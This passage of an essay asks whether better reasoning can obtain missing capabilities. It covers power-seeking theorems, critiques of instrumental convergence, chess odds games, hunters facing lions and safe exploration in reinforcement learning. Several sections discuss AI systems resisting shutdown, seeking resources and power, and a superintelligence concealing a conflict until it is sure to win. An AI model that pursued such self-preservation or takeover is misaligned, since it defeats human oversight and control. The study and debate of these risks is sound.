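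Observers overlook dangers as well as opportunities. The sand may miss, the pipe may come off the wall, and the lion may jump higher than the person expects. Overlooked possibilities favour the agent overall only if it discovers useful options faster than its surroundings produce unpleasant surprises. This is plausible for a very good reasoner with decades to experiment, but much less so for someone with one second and one attempt.

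### Why almost any goal favours gaining capabilities

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this argument as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things, such as survival and resources, make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

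Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function $R$ assigns a reward to each. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbf{E}_{R}\bigl[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

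Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over being in $s$ now. $\mathbf{E}_R$ averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing just because the future is long. The power of a state is therefore how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals, whereas empowerment doesn't depend on goals.

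Suppose a person is standing at the yard's open gate. If they stay, they will be dead from then on. If they leave, they can settle in a village, in a forest or on the coast. Each of these four endings has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the person is so patient that only the ending matters. Being dead has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. Being outside has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three. Leaving is optimal for three quarters of the reward functions, because three of the four endings are outside and each ending is equally likely to be the best.

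The general proof relies on symmetry. If death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the village's makes leaving the best choice. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four endings, and leaving is best in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies "tend to" seek power, meaning that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions in environments with symmetries like this one. These include many environments in which something can destroy the agent or shut it down.

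The theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. The count also includes reward functions that no one is likely to give an agent, such as those that rank being dead above everything else. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the result from optimal policies to the ones that real systems learn.

The tendency has exceptions even within the theory. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to one with 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. An imagined walk gives the same figures. From a gate, a lane leads to the village and the coast, while a hill path leads to the forest and also joins the lane further on. The hill path keeps all three destinations open, but it is a detour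 for everyone who doesn't prefer the forest.

### What philosophers dispute

Several philosophers have since asked how much follows from instrumental convergence. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals and that agents will pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. A person may know that a rifle would be useful and still refuse to steal one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that for predictions of catastrophe to hold, agents would also have to find it acceptable to disempower humanity completely in order to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that countries seek power without destroying all their rivals, partly because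 they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He thinks these biases give only weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Someone who stops wanting to reach the coast no longer has that goal, so they aren't failing to pursue a goal they have.

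Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but concludes that the idea may not help much with prediction. It is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For instance, a rifle is more useful than a boat to someone who has to live among lions, but less useful to someone who wants to leave an island. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which serves almost any goal. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, takes the arguments that AI systems will seek power seriously enough to examine their consequences, though he guesses that these systems won't seek it insatiably.

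### Wanting a capability and being able to get it

Most of this debate is about what agents will try to get. Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right about that, an agent can have an excellent reason to want something and no way to get it. The person in the yard has a very strong reason to want a rifle, since nearly everything they hope to do tomorrow depends on surviving today. But their goals affect only which available policy they choose, and none of those policies produces a rifle within a second.

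Turner and colleagues' definition of power gives the same result. Every path from the yard leads to death within moments, so if the person is treated as a very patient agent, their power is already 1/2, the same as if they were dead. Since no movement leads to a state with more power, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one movement to another.

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence acknowledge this gap. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay that defends such worries against Kelly and others, treats carrying out a plan as separate from working it out. It grants that obtaining and refining raw materials might be the main limit on a new, self-improving artificial intelligence, because the physical world is slow. It then assumes that the machine has the materials, thanks to "some unspecified general villainy", and discusses the machine's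 thinking. That assumption is reasonable in an essay about thinking, but it is what Baumann and Vinding doubt.

The authors also differ in how strong their claims are:

| Author | Claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | The right knowledge can bring about any transformation that the laws of nature allow | Always, but only within the limits that time and resources set; he doesn't guarantee that anyone will create the knowledge |
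| Yudkowsky | A much better reasoner will find ways to act that weaker reasoners can't foresee | Usually, given time to act and some channel to the outside world |
| Omohundro | Advanced AI systems will seek resources and protect themselves | By default, unless their designers prevent it |
| Bostrom | Many kinds of intelligent agent will pursue the same useful means | Probably, for a wide range of goals and situations |
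| Turner and colleagues | Seeking power is optimal | For most reward functions, in environments with certain symmetries |
| Gallow | Rationality favours some of the means on Bostrom's list | A bias, which other desires can outweigh |
| Tarsney | Power is useful for a wide range of goals | True to some extent, and most useful for predicting agents close to absolute power |

Only Deutsch and Yudkowsky make claims about whether an agent can get what it lacks, and neither claim implies that a person already caught by the lion can escape by reasoning. Deutsch's claim allows for transformations that are impossible in the time available, and Yudkowsky's examples all involve agents that have a long time to act. Their disagreement with Baumann and Vinding is therefore about agents that have days or years, some tools to start with and perhaps other people to help.

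## The view that the surroundings decide how much reasoning is worth

A third answer, which Lukas Gloor defends in his conversation with Baumann, is that better reasoning helps a great deal in some surroundings and hardly at all in others. He writes that in simple places without tools, a lion will eat Einstein, though perhaps not a local hunter experienced in protecting himself from lions. He thinks differences in intelligence matter far more in complex places full of tools, where most people now live.

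Gloor applies the same idea to a superintelligence. In the Stone Age, it would most likely achieve nothing special, because it might run out of electricity before it could influence anything. Today it would have a better chance because more tools are within its reach, and in a hundred years its task might be even easier if nobody protected the tools from it. He mentions a *Die Hard* film in which a computer controls the street lights, which could happen only in a society that was already heavily computerized.

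The machine in Gloor's Stone Age example lacks tools, and its power supply is also running down. A person with the same mind would have hands and could live on local food for decades, so some of the machine's helplessness comes from its embodiment and limited power.

Gloor also lists features of surroundings that seem to him to make intelligence more useful. Only the examples in the fifth and last rows of the table are his.

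| Feature | Why it helps the better reasoner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | What worked once will work again | A lock whose code stays the same |
| The right difficulty | Weaker reasoners fail, but success is possible | Chess, as opposed to noughts and crosses or a lottery |
| Variety | There are many things to explore | A city, as opposed to a bare yard |
| Useful objects | Somebody has already shaped things to serve common purposes | Roads, rifles, libraries |
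| Insights that transfer | One discovery applies in many places | Human language, programming languages |
| Data | There is something to learn from | Published measurements |
| Room for discovery | The best methods are not yet common knowledge | Most of the world, as opposed to poker |

The yard does badly on this list. It is lawful, because lions behave in fairly regular ways, but it has almost nothing in it to use or explore.

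### Amodei on diminishing returns

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares intelligence with economic factors of production such as labour and land (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei therefore asks how much extra intelligence adds in a given situation, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

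*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive guide to the essay, lists his five limiting factors. Experiments take real time, some problems need data that nobody has yet, and some systems are inherently complex. People may resist a change or have to stay involved in carrying it out, and physical laws set hard limits. A good reasoner might overcome people's resistance by persuading them, but persuasion has no effect on physical processes such as cell division.

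Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he thinks it will find more and more ways around them, except for physical laws, which are absolute. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks he still makes the limits too firm, because nobody can be confident that most of them are impossible to get around. This is a reason to doubt that the limits are firm, but it doesn't prove that they can be overcome.

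### One formula for both views

Gloor claims that tools make reasoning more valuable, and Amodei that extra reasoning adds less and less while everything else stays the same. Both claims follow if reasoning and physical means are complements, so that neither achieves much without the other. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build this into a production function, a formula for the output that given inputs can produce. In their account, physical capabilities let people affect the world, and intelligence lets them do it well. A simplified version with equal weights is

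$$Y = \left(\frac{P^{\rho} + I^{\rho}}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $P$ stands for physical means, $I$ for reasoning and $Y$ for output. The number $\rho$ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is 1, they are perfect substitutes and output is simply their average. If $\rho$ is below 0, they are complements. Setting $\rho$ to −1 gives $Y = 2PI/(P+I)$, which produces these outputs:

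| | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 10 | Reasoning 100 | Unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical means 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Physical means 10 | 1.8 | 10 | 18.2 | 20 |
| Physical means 100 | 1.98 | 18.2 | 100 | 200 |

The top row shows Amodei's diminishing returns. Multiplying reasoning by 100 doesn't quite double the output, and no further improvement in reasoning can take it past 2. This row also matches the earlier formula for speeding up a project in which thinking takes half the time. The differences between rows illustrate Gloor's claim. The same hundredfold improvement adds about 1 unit of output in the poorest surroundings, 16 in the middle row and 98 in the richest. With no physical means, output is zero however good the reasoning, as it is for the person in the yard.

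If the two inputs were perfect substitutes, the hundredfold improvement would add 49.5 units in every row, and output could grow without limit. The result therefore depends heavily on $\rho$, which Kording and Marinescu take from the relationship between labour and machinery in manufacturing. They assume that reasoning complements physical means to the same degree, but have not measured it.

They offer some evidence that the returns to intelligence level off. People with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and among the very highest earners cognitive ability declines slightly as income rises. Adding researchers and publications has brought smaller and smaller contributions to science. They also know of no recipe that dramatically increases how much people enjoy food. But the findings about IQ and earnings cover only the human range of ability. The recipe example considers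 only what cooks can do with the kitchen they have, and people also invented refrigerators and fertilizer, which improved what cooks had to work with.

Inventions like these turn reasoning into physical means. The table describes a single moment, and an agent that uses its output to get better tools moves down it row by row. The faster it moves, the less time the limit in its present row matters.

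### Rivals in the same surroundings

The table also leaves out competitors, although Vinding's reply to Gloor, as mentioned earlier, is partly that richer surroundings hold more capable rivals.

The formula shows when each of them is right. Suppose an agent with reasoning of 100 competes with a rival whose reasoning is 10:

| What the two sides have | Agent's output | Rival's output |
|---|---|---|
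| Physical means of 1 each | 1.98 | 1.8 |
| Physical means of 100 each | 100 | 18.2 |
| Means of 100 each, and tools that raise the rival's reasoning to 50 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Means of 1 for the agent and 10 for the rival | 1.98 | 10 |

Gloor expects richer surroundings to increase the better reasoner's lead. This holds when both sides have the same tools and the tools don't change how well either side reasons. The lead shrinks if the tools also make the rival a better reasoner, and disappears if only the rival has them.

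Gloor gives an example that favours Vinding. In 2017 he thought the best poker player probably had a smaller advantage over the average player than the best player had five years earlier, because teaching sites and software had spread good strategy. He replies that poker is a narrow game in which people have already found most of the easy improvements, unlike gaining influence in the world. He may well be right, but his claim then depends on how much others have left to discover about gaining influence.

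They also disagree about whether reasoning is one quantity, as the formula assumes. Vinding agrees with Gloor that the mathematician John von Neumann had an exceptional mind, but doubts that von Neumann would have been any good at taking over the world. Vinding also suggests that the size of the world economy predicts a random person's ability to achieve goals much better than that person's IQ does.

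### Chess with missing pieces

Chess provides a clean test of how far reasoning can make up for weaker means, because one can remove a piece from the stronger side without changing how well it thinks. Players call this giving odds. They measure playing strength with Elo ratings, which predict a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R)/400}}$$

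A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Masters are rated around 2,200 and the best humans a little over 2,800.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described playing the chess program Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. Titotal estimated their own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549, which gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million on equal terms. Titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen, and the results were about even when it had no bishops. With only a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed some 30 more to win one. Titotal lost every game when only a knight was missing.

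The winning method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a full set 39, and a set without a queen 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights leaves 27 points against 18, which raises the advantage from 30% to 50%. An extra rook was worth less than its usual 5 points because it starts in a corner and does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back much of the difference.

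Stockfish is a poor engine for this test, however, because it chooses moves as if the opponent will always make the best reply. In a lost position, a player who understands human weaknesses would set traps that a perfect opponent would avoid. For this reason, titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish.

Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, to play at odds against people. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, gives the record to beat as 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, set by the program Komodo Dragon playing without a knight in three matches against grandmasters. The new versions have networks trained for odds games, and a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says they trained against programs that imitate human players.

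Searching further ahead used to improve these programs' play only up to a point. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that with deeper search than that, the program began to play like an ordinary engine and did worse in odds games. The commenter attributes this to the deeper search finding the correct replies to the program's own best traps. A new search method largely avoided the problem and added 150 Elo points against people online.

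The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the programs on his home computers. He reports the match results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The other results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Missing from the engine | Opponents | Time for the human | Engine's result |
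|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz, a few minutes a game | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura, 2025 | Bullet, about a minute a game | Drew the match |
| Rook | Players in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem rated 1,900 to 2,463, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
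| Queen, with a knight missing from the human's side | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong's win was exceptional. Kaufman had offered \$300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games, and other grandmasters tried and failed. The runner-up lost 25–32. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average, and people often failed to win even when they were still a piece ahead near the end.

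These results change the meaning of titotal's experiment, in which an ordinary amateur easily beat Stockfish when it had no queen. Kaufman estimates that in blitz a person now needs to be nearly an international master, a rank just below grandmaster, to break even with the version of Leela that also starts without a queen. Both engines have the same handicap, but this version of Leela has learned what mistakes people make.

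Some online results make the engine look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they win regularly, and that they play worse because they copy the engine's fast pace. The Jerusalem event avoided most of this by having people play at a club, with prize money for wins and draws. The engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once, while its opponents had hours to think. Nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Kaufman estimates from these games that in slow chess the engine would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 if it started without a rook, and about 2,600 if it started without a knight.

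The engine did much worse when its opponents had more time to think. With a rook missing, it performed at about 2,909 in blitz against the top players and at 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. That gap is nearly 100 points wider than the roughly 500 Kaufman would normally expect between blitz and slow chess. This would fit the idea that extra thinking helps a player more when they have extra pieces, but the two groups of players were different and the estimates are rough.

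The value of a piece also depends on who is playing. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman, rated about 2,400, says he would break even without a knight against students rated around 1,800. An 1,800 player could play without a knight against someone rated 1,400, and among average eight-year-olds an extra knight might be worth only 50 rating points. Beginners lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters.

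Hintze found a different pattern in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, a 2022 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He had Stockfish play itself at 20 search depths and with 21 starting sets of pieces, including the full set. Versions that looked only a few moves ahead lost more rating points from a missing piece than those that looked far ahead. Hintze calls this somewhat counterintuitive and thinks it may be partly because strong engines draw more often. A shallow search makes different mistakes from a human beginner, so Kaufman's experience is probably the better guide to people. Neither pattern supports a fixed rate at which reasoning makes up for lost pieces.

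Any engine, however strong, will lose if it starts with enough pieces missing. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat the program after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once few pieces remained, the commenter could check every move the engine might make. Hintze points out that a king alone, or with a single bishop or knight, cannot win, so more calculation would not help.

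### How far a chessboard resembles the world

titotal wrote the post in answer to Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. titotal's objection was that an amateur can beat a grandmaster with a large enough advantage in pieces, but titotal also cautioned that the games say little about how large an advantage people would need in a real conflict.

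Chess understates what reasoning can do in some ways. A player cannot invent a new piece, hide one or persuade the opponent's knights to change sides, whereas titotal notes that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal. *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong discussion of the post, raises another difference. A losing chess player could knock the board over, but would forfeit unless they could also overpower the opponent and the judges. Outside a game, an agent may be able to change what the contest is about, or avoid it until ready. A commenter on titotal's page argues that a superintelligence would make sure of winning before letting people discover that there was a fight.

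In other ways chess overstates the value of reasoning. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the engine can easily practise against itself or a simulated opponent. The engine also keeps most of its material when handicapped, about 77% by the usual count without a queen and 92% without a knight. titotal points out that a machine whose makers discovered it early might face all the world's armies while depending on people for electricity, a much greater imbalance than a missing queen.

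The length of a game matters too. Kaufman describes the engine as gradually reducing its disadvantage until one serious human error makes the game close. This takes dozens of moves, but the person in the yard gets only one.

### People who face lions with little equipment

In 1953 four Ju/'hoan hunters in the Nyae Nyae area of the Kalahari, in what is now Namibia, followed a wildebeest they had shot with a poisoned arrow. They found it dying, with two lionesses close by and a larger group a little way off. According to Baynes-Rock and Thomas, in *We Are Not Equals*, the men walked slowly towards the nearest lioness, tossing pebbles that landed near her. They spoke calmly, addressed her by respectful names and told her that the meat was theirs. At first she didn't move. Then she turned back, the second lioness followed, and after pacing about all the lions left. John Marshall, a member of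 a visiting expedition, filmed the encounter.

Their weapons would have been little help in a fight. The arrow poison took several days to kill a lion, which would have had plenty of time to retaliate. Their spears were about as long as a lion's reach, and they had no shields. But without the poisoned arrow, there would have been no wildebeest to claim.

The hunters did know a lot about these lions. People and lions had long shared the waterholes of Nyae Nyae, and the Ju/'hoansi said that if people didn't hunt the lions, the lions wouldn't hunt them. An unpublished study of 1,500 deaths among the Ju/'hoansi between 1910 and 1969 found only two that people attributed to lions, one of them doubtful. Baynes-Rock and Thomas think the lions had a tradition of leaving people alone, which cubs learned from adults.

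About twenty years later, John's sister Elizabeth Marshall Thomas, who co-wrote the article, tried the same method in Etosha National Park, also in Namibia. She had gone to collect some equipment and found a lioness lying beside it. She picked up a pebble, approached slowly, spoke respectfully and tossed the pebble nearby. The lioness charged, and Thomas escaped by jumping into her van.

Thomas's knowledge was accurate for Nyae Nyae but wrong for Etosha, where the park authorities had expelled the resident hunter-gatherers in 1954. But she was also alone, whereas there had been four hunters, so her experience does not show the effect of knowledge by itself. A man collecting firewood in Uganda, who also seems to have been alone, tried to drive a lion away from an antelope it was eating, and the lion mauled him severely.

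Group size appears to matter when people try to take meat from lions. White, Bertola and colleagues (2024), in *Human procurement of meat from lion (Panthera leo) kills*, surveyed lion researchers and others who know lions well. Respondents reported people taking meat from the kills of lions or other carnivores in 12 of the 15 African countries covered, and about half of the answers about method described people chasing lions off. White saw five men with machetes and long poles approach two lionesses and four cubs that had just begun to feed. The lions scattered, and the men carried away the whole antelope. White and colleagues write that lions often don't defend a kill when people approach in groups, but they also cite many reports of large carnivores killing people who tried to take their food.

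In that case the machetes and poles may also have helped, since they made five people look more dangerous. Nobody has compared groups with and without weapons facing the same lions, so it is uncertain how much the weapons contributed. The history of Uganda suggests that the presence of weapons in an area is not enough to keep lions away. Many hunters there carried guns, and the authorities paid rewards for killing lions until 1959. Yet Baynes-Rock and Thomas cite official records of 275 attacks on people between 1923 and 1994, about three quarters of them fatal. Uganda had far more people than Nyae Nyae, however, so the totals do not show where an individual was safer.

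Alltop's *Eating and living with Lions*, a repost of a film-maker's account, describes how three Dorobo hunters in East Africa walked up to 15 lions and took meat from their fresh kill. One of the hunters, Rakita, says that anyone who decides to steal from lions has to be committed. The hunters study the animals closely and track them quietly, but still fear being mauled.

Not every report of stolen meat involves a confrontation. Leiden University's *Villagers steal meat from lions* (2009) describes hungry villagers in northern Cameroon taking lions' prey. Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans steal food from lions* recounts how researchers returned to a carcass and found that somebody had stripped it with a knife, but they couldn't tell whether people had driven the lions off or the lions had already gone. Successful thefts are more likely to be filmed than failed ones, and the survey did not count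 failed attempts, so nobody can calculate the hunters' chance of success from these accounts.

These cases support Gloor's guess about Einstein and the experienced hunter, but suggest that the hunter's main advantages are local knowledge and companions rather than better reasoning. Einstein could have joined the four men and perhaps learned their method in an afternoon, but he could not have worked out from physics that it would work in Nyae Nyae and fail in Etosha.

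The hunters also chose when to approach, and the lions had room to leave and little reason to attack, none of which is true in the yard.

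## When a missing capability can be reached, and when it cannot

The Ju/'hoan hunters learned about lions over many years, and they could use what they learned only because they survived those years. Similarly, an agent can gain a capability it lacks only if some sequence of its available actions leads to that capability, and if it completes the sequence before something stops it.

One formula covers both conditions. Let $s$ be the agent's present state, $G$ the set of states in which it has the capability, and $T$ the time it has left. The best chance that any policy $\pi$ offers is

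$$P_T^{*}(s) = \sup_{\pi}\, \Pr(\text{the agent enters } G \text{ within time } T \mid s, \pi)$$

This ceiling is like the one for a fixed moment, except that the agent's action set can change along the way. A person cannot fire a rifle that is inside a gun cabinet, but they may be able to open the cabinet, take out the rifle, and then fire it. If $G$ means "holding a loaded rifle" and $T$ is one second, the formula gives 0 for a person in the yard. The claim that a good enough reasoner can always get what it lacks means that $P_T^{*}(s)$ is close to 1 from every starting point, for every capability that the laws of nature allow.

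### Worlds in which an agent can undo every mistake

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, assumes a world where this is true if $T$ is large enough. Theorists usually model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They call such a world communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy.

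In 2010 Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer used a number called the diameter to describe how hard it is to get around in such a world. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes it as

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbf{E}\bigl[\tau_\pi(s \to s')\bigr]$$

Here $\tau_\pi(s \to s')$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $s'$. Each pair of states has a policy that is fastest on average, and the diameter is the longest of these average times. A corridor of ten squares has a diameter of 9 if the agent moves one square per step. If half of all attempted moves fail and leave the agent where it was, the diameter is 18.

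The diameter limits how much reward a learner can lose through a mistake, because an agent that enters a bad part of the world can return to a good part in about $D$ steps or fewer, on average. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved a limit on how much reward their learning program, UCRL2, loses compared with an agent that knows the world from the start. According to Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, the loss over $T$ steps in a communicating world with $S$ states and $A$ actions grows no faster than $D S\sqrt{AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. If the diameter doubles, the program needs about four times as many steps to get the same guarantee per step.

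If the diameter is finite, no action can permanently stop an agent with no deadline from getting what it lacks, though getting it may take a million years.

A trap breaks this condition. *Logarithmic regret bounds for continuous-time average-reward Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that a world with finitely many states has a finite diameter if and only if it is communicating. Adding a single "dead" state, from which no action leads to any other state, makes the diameter infinite, so the guarantee for UCRL2 no longer gives a finite bound.

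An agent may also be unable to tell an unreachable state from one that is hard to reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes an agent that can get an average reward of 1/2 per step where it is, or try an action that might take it to a state where the reward is 1. The action works with probability $\varepsilon$ per attempt. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, every attempt is wasted, but if $\varepsilon$ is small and positive, the agent should keep trying. A hundred failures in a row don't show that $\varepsilon$ is 0, because they would happen 37% of the time if $\varepsilon$ were 0.01. The paper proves that a program that learns efficiently when the better state is reachable must waste more attempts when it is unreachable than a program would need to in a world where every state can be reached from every other.

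### Making a spear before the lion comes

Suppose an unarmed person in open country wants a spear. They need two hours to find a straight branch and three hours to carve it. In each hour there is a 0.1 chance that a lion comes, and a lion that finds them without a finished spear kills them. If each hour carries a chance $h$ of death and the work takes $n$ hours, the person finishes with probability

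$$(1-h)^n$$

If getting a spear takes five hours, the chance of finishing it before the lion comes is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. Someone who remembers where a suitable branch lies can start carving at once, which raises the chance to $0.9^3$, or 0.73. That gain of 0.14 comes entirely from better reasoning and memory. If nobody can carve a spear by hand in less than three hours, and nothing can make the lion less likely to come, further improvements in reasoning cannot raise the chance above 0.73.

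In this example, the work of getting a spear takes only three hours, but the expected time for an unarmed person to have one is infinite because 27% of the time the person dies first. When an agent can enter a state it can't leave, such as death, the probability of reaching a goal in time is therefore a more useful measure than the expected time to reach it.

A better planner might also find a way to reduce the danger. If there are thorn bushes nearby, the person could spend an hour piling up branches as a fence that cuts the hourly risk to 0.02. Their chance of finishing the spear is then $0.9 \times 0.98^3$, or 0.85. The fence improves the odds for someone with three hours of carving left, but with only one hour left, finishing the spear right away is slightly better (0.90) than building the fence first (0.88). Where there are no thorn bushes, the chance of finishing three hours of carving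 stays at 0.73.

One capability can make others easier to reach. Suppose the person needs another 27 hours after finishing the spear to build a hut. At the original risk, the probability of completing both is 0.04. If having the spear lowers the hourly risk to 0.02, the probability rises to 0.42. This gives some support to the view that a good reasoner's capabilities will build on one another, but the person still has to survive the first three hours without any of them.

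### Learning by trying things that can kill

The person in this example knows how to make a spear and what the risks are. An agent that doesn't know its world has to try actions to find out which are useful, and some may be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent cannot always both explore enough to learn the best behaviour and stay safe.

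The theorem is about asymptotically optimal agents. In any world whose probabilities a computer program could describe, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Past mistakes don't count against it, so an agent in a trap is behaving optimally in this sense, because no other policy would do better from there.

The theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings rewards close to the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues then show that for any event one cares to name, the event either happens at some point or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is "the agent is destroyed", then the agent either dies or reaches a point after which it has no recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. The proof runs roughly as follows:

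1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a certain number of times, such as jumping off a cliff, and never tries it again although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try brings the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every world must become optimal in that one as well, so it cannot pass up the extra try forever.
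4. The same argument applies after every further try, so the agent tries everything that it keeps having the chance to try, and does so infinitely often.
5. If one of those things kills it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, this is about 0.00004 after a thousand tries, and it keeps falling towards zero.

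Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person who can find no way to hurt themselves has usually lost much of their freedom. Their example is mental hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous. The word may not fit every case, since an agent could conceivably become so secure that nothing it did could destroy it. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. These agents are either destroyed or stop getting regular opportunities to destroy themselves.

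The theorem applies only to an agent that refuses to rule out any computable world in advance, and it doesn't establish how soon that agent dies. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he accepted that he might be missing out on flight. Most people also choose not to test this by jumping off cliffs, which means they are not asymptotically optimal.

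Caution can make an agent miss out on reward, which Cohen and colleagues illustrate with an agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 on every step from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to "never" and 1/4 to "from the start", and it values each step's reward at 0.9 times that of the step before. At the beginning, the second action is worth trying once, because doing so has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for staying with the first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the second action would start giving rewards at step 1,000.

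An agent can instead learn from someone who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it expects to learn enough from watching. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where many squares were traps, and entering one brought a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

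Mentee isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, because it may never learn what is in parts of the world the mentor avoids. It isn't guaranteed to be safe either, because it can still misjudge a situation when it acts by itself. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood, in which parents try to make sure a child can recover from whatever goes wrong: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not."

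### An agent that can lose its own parts

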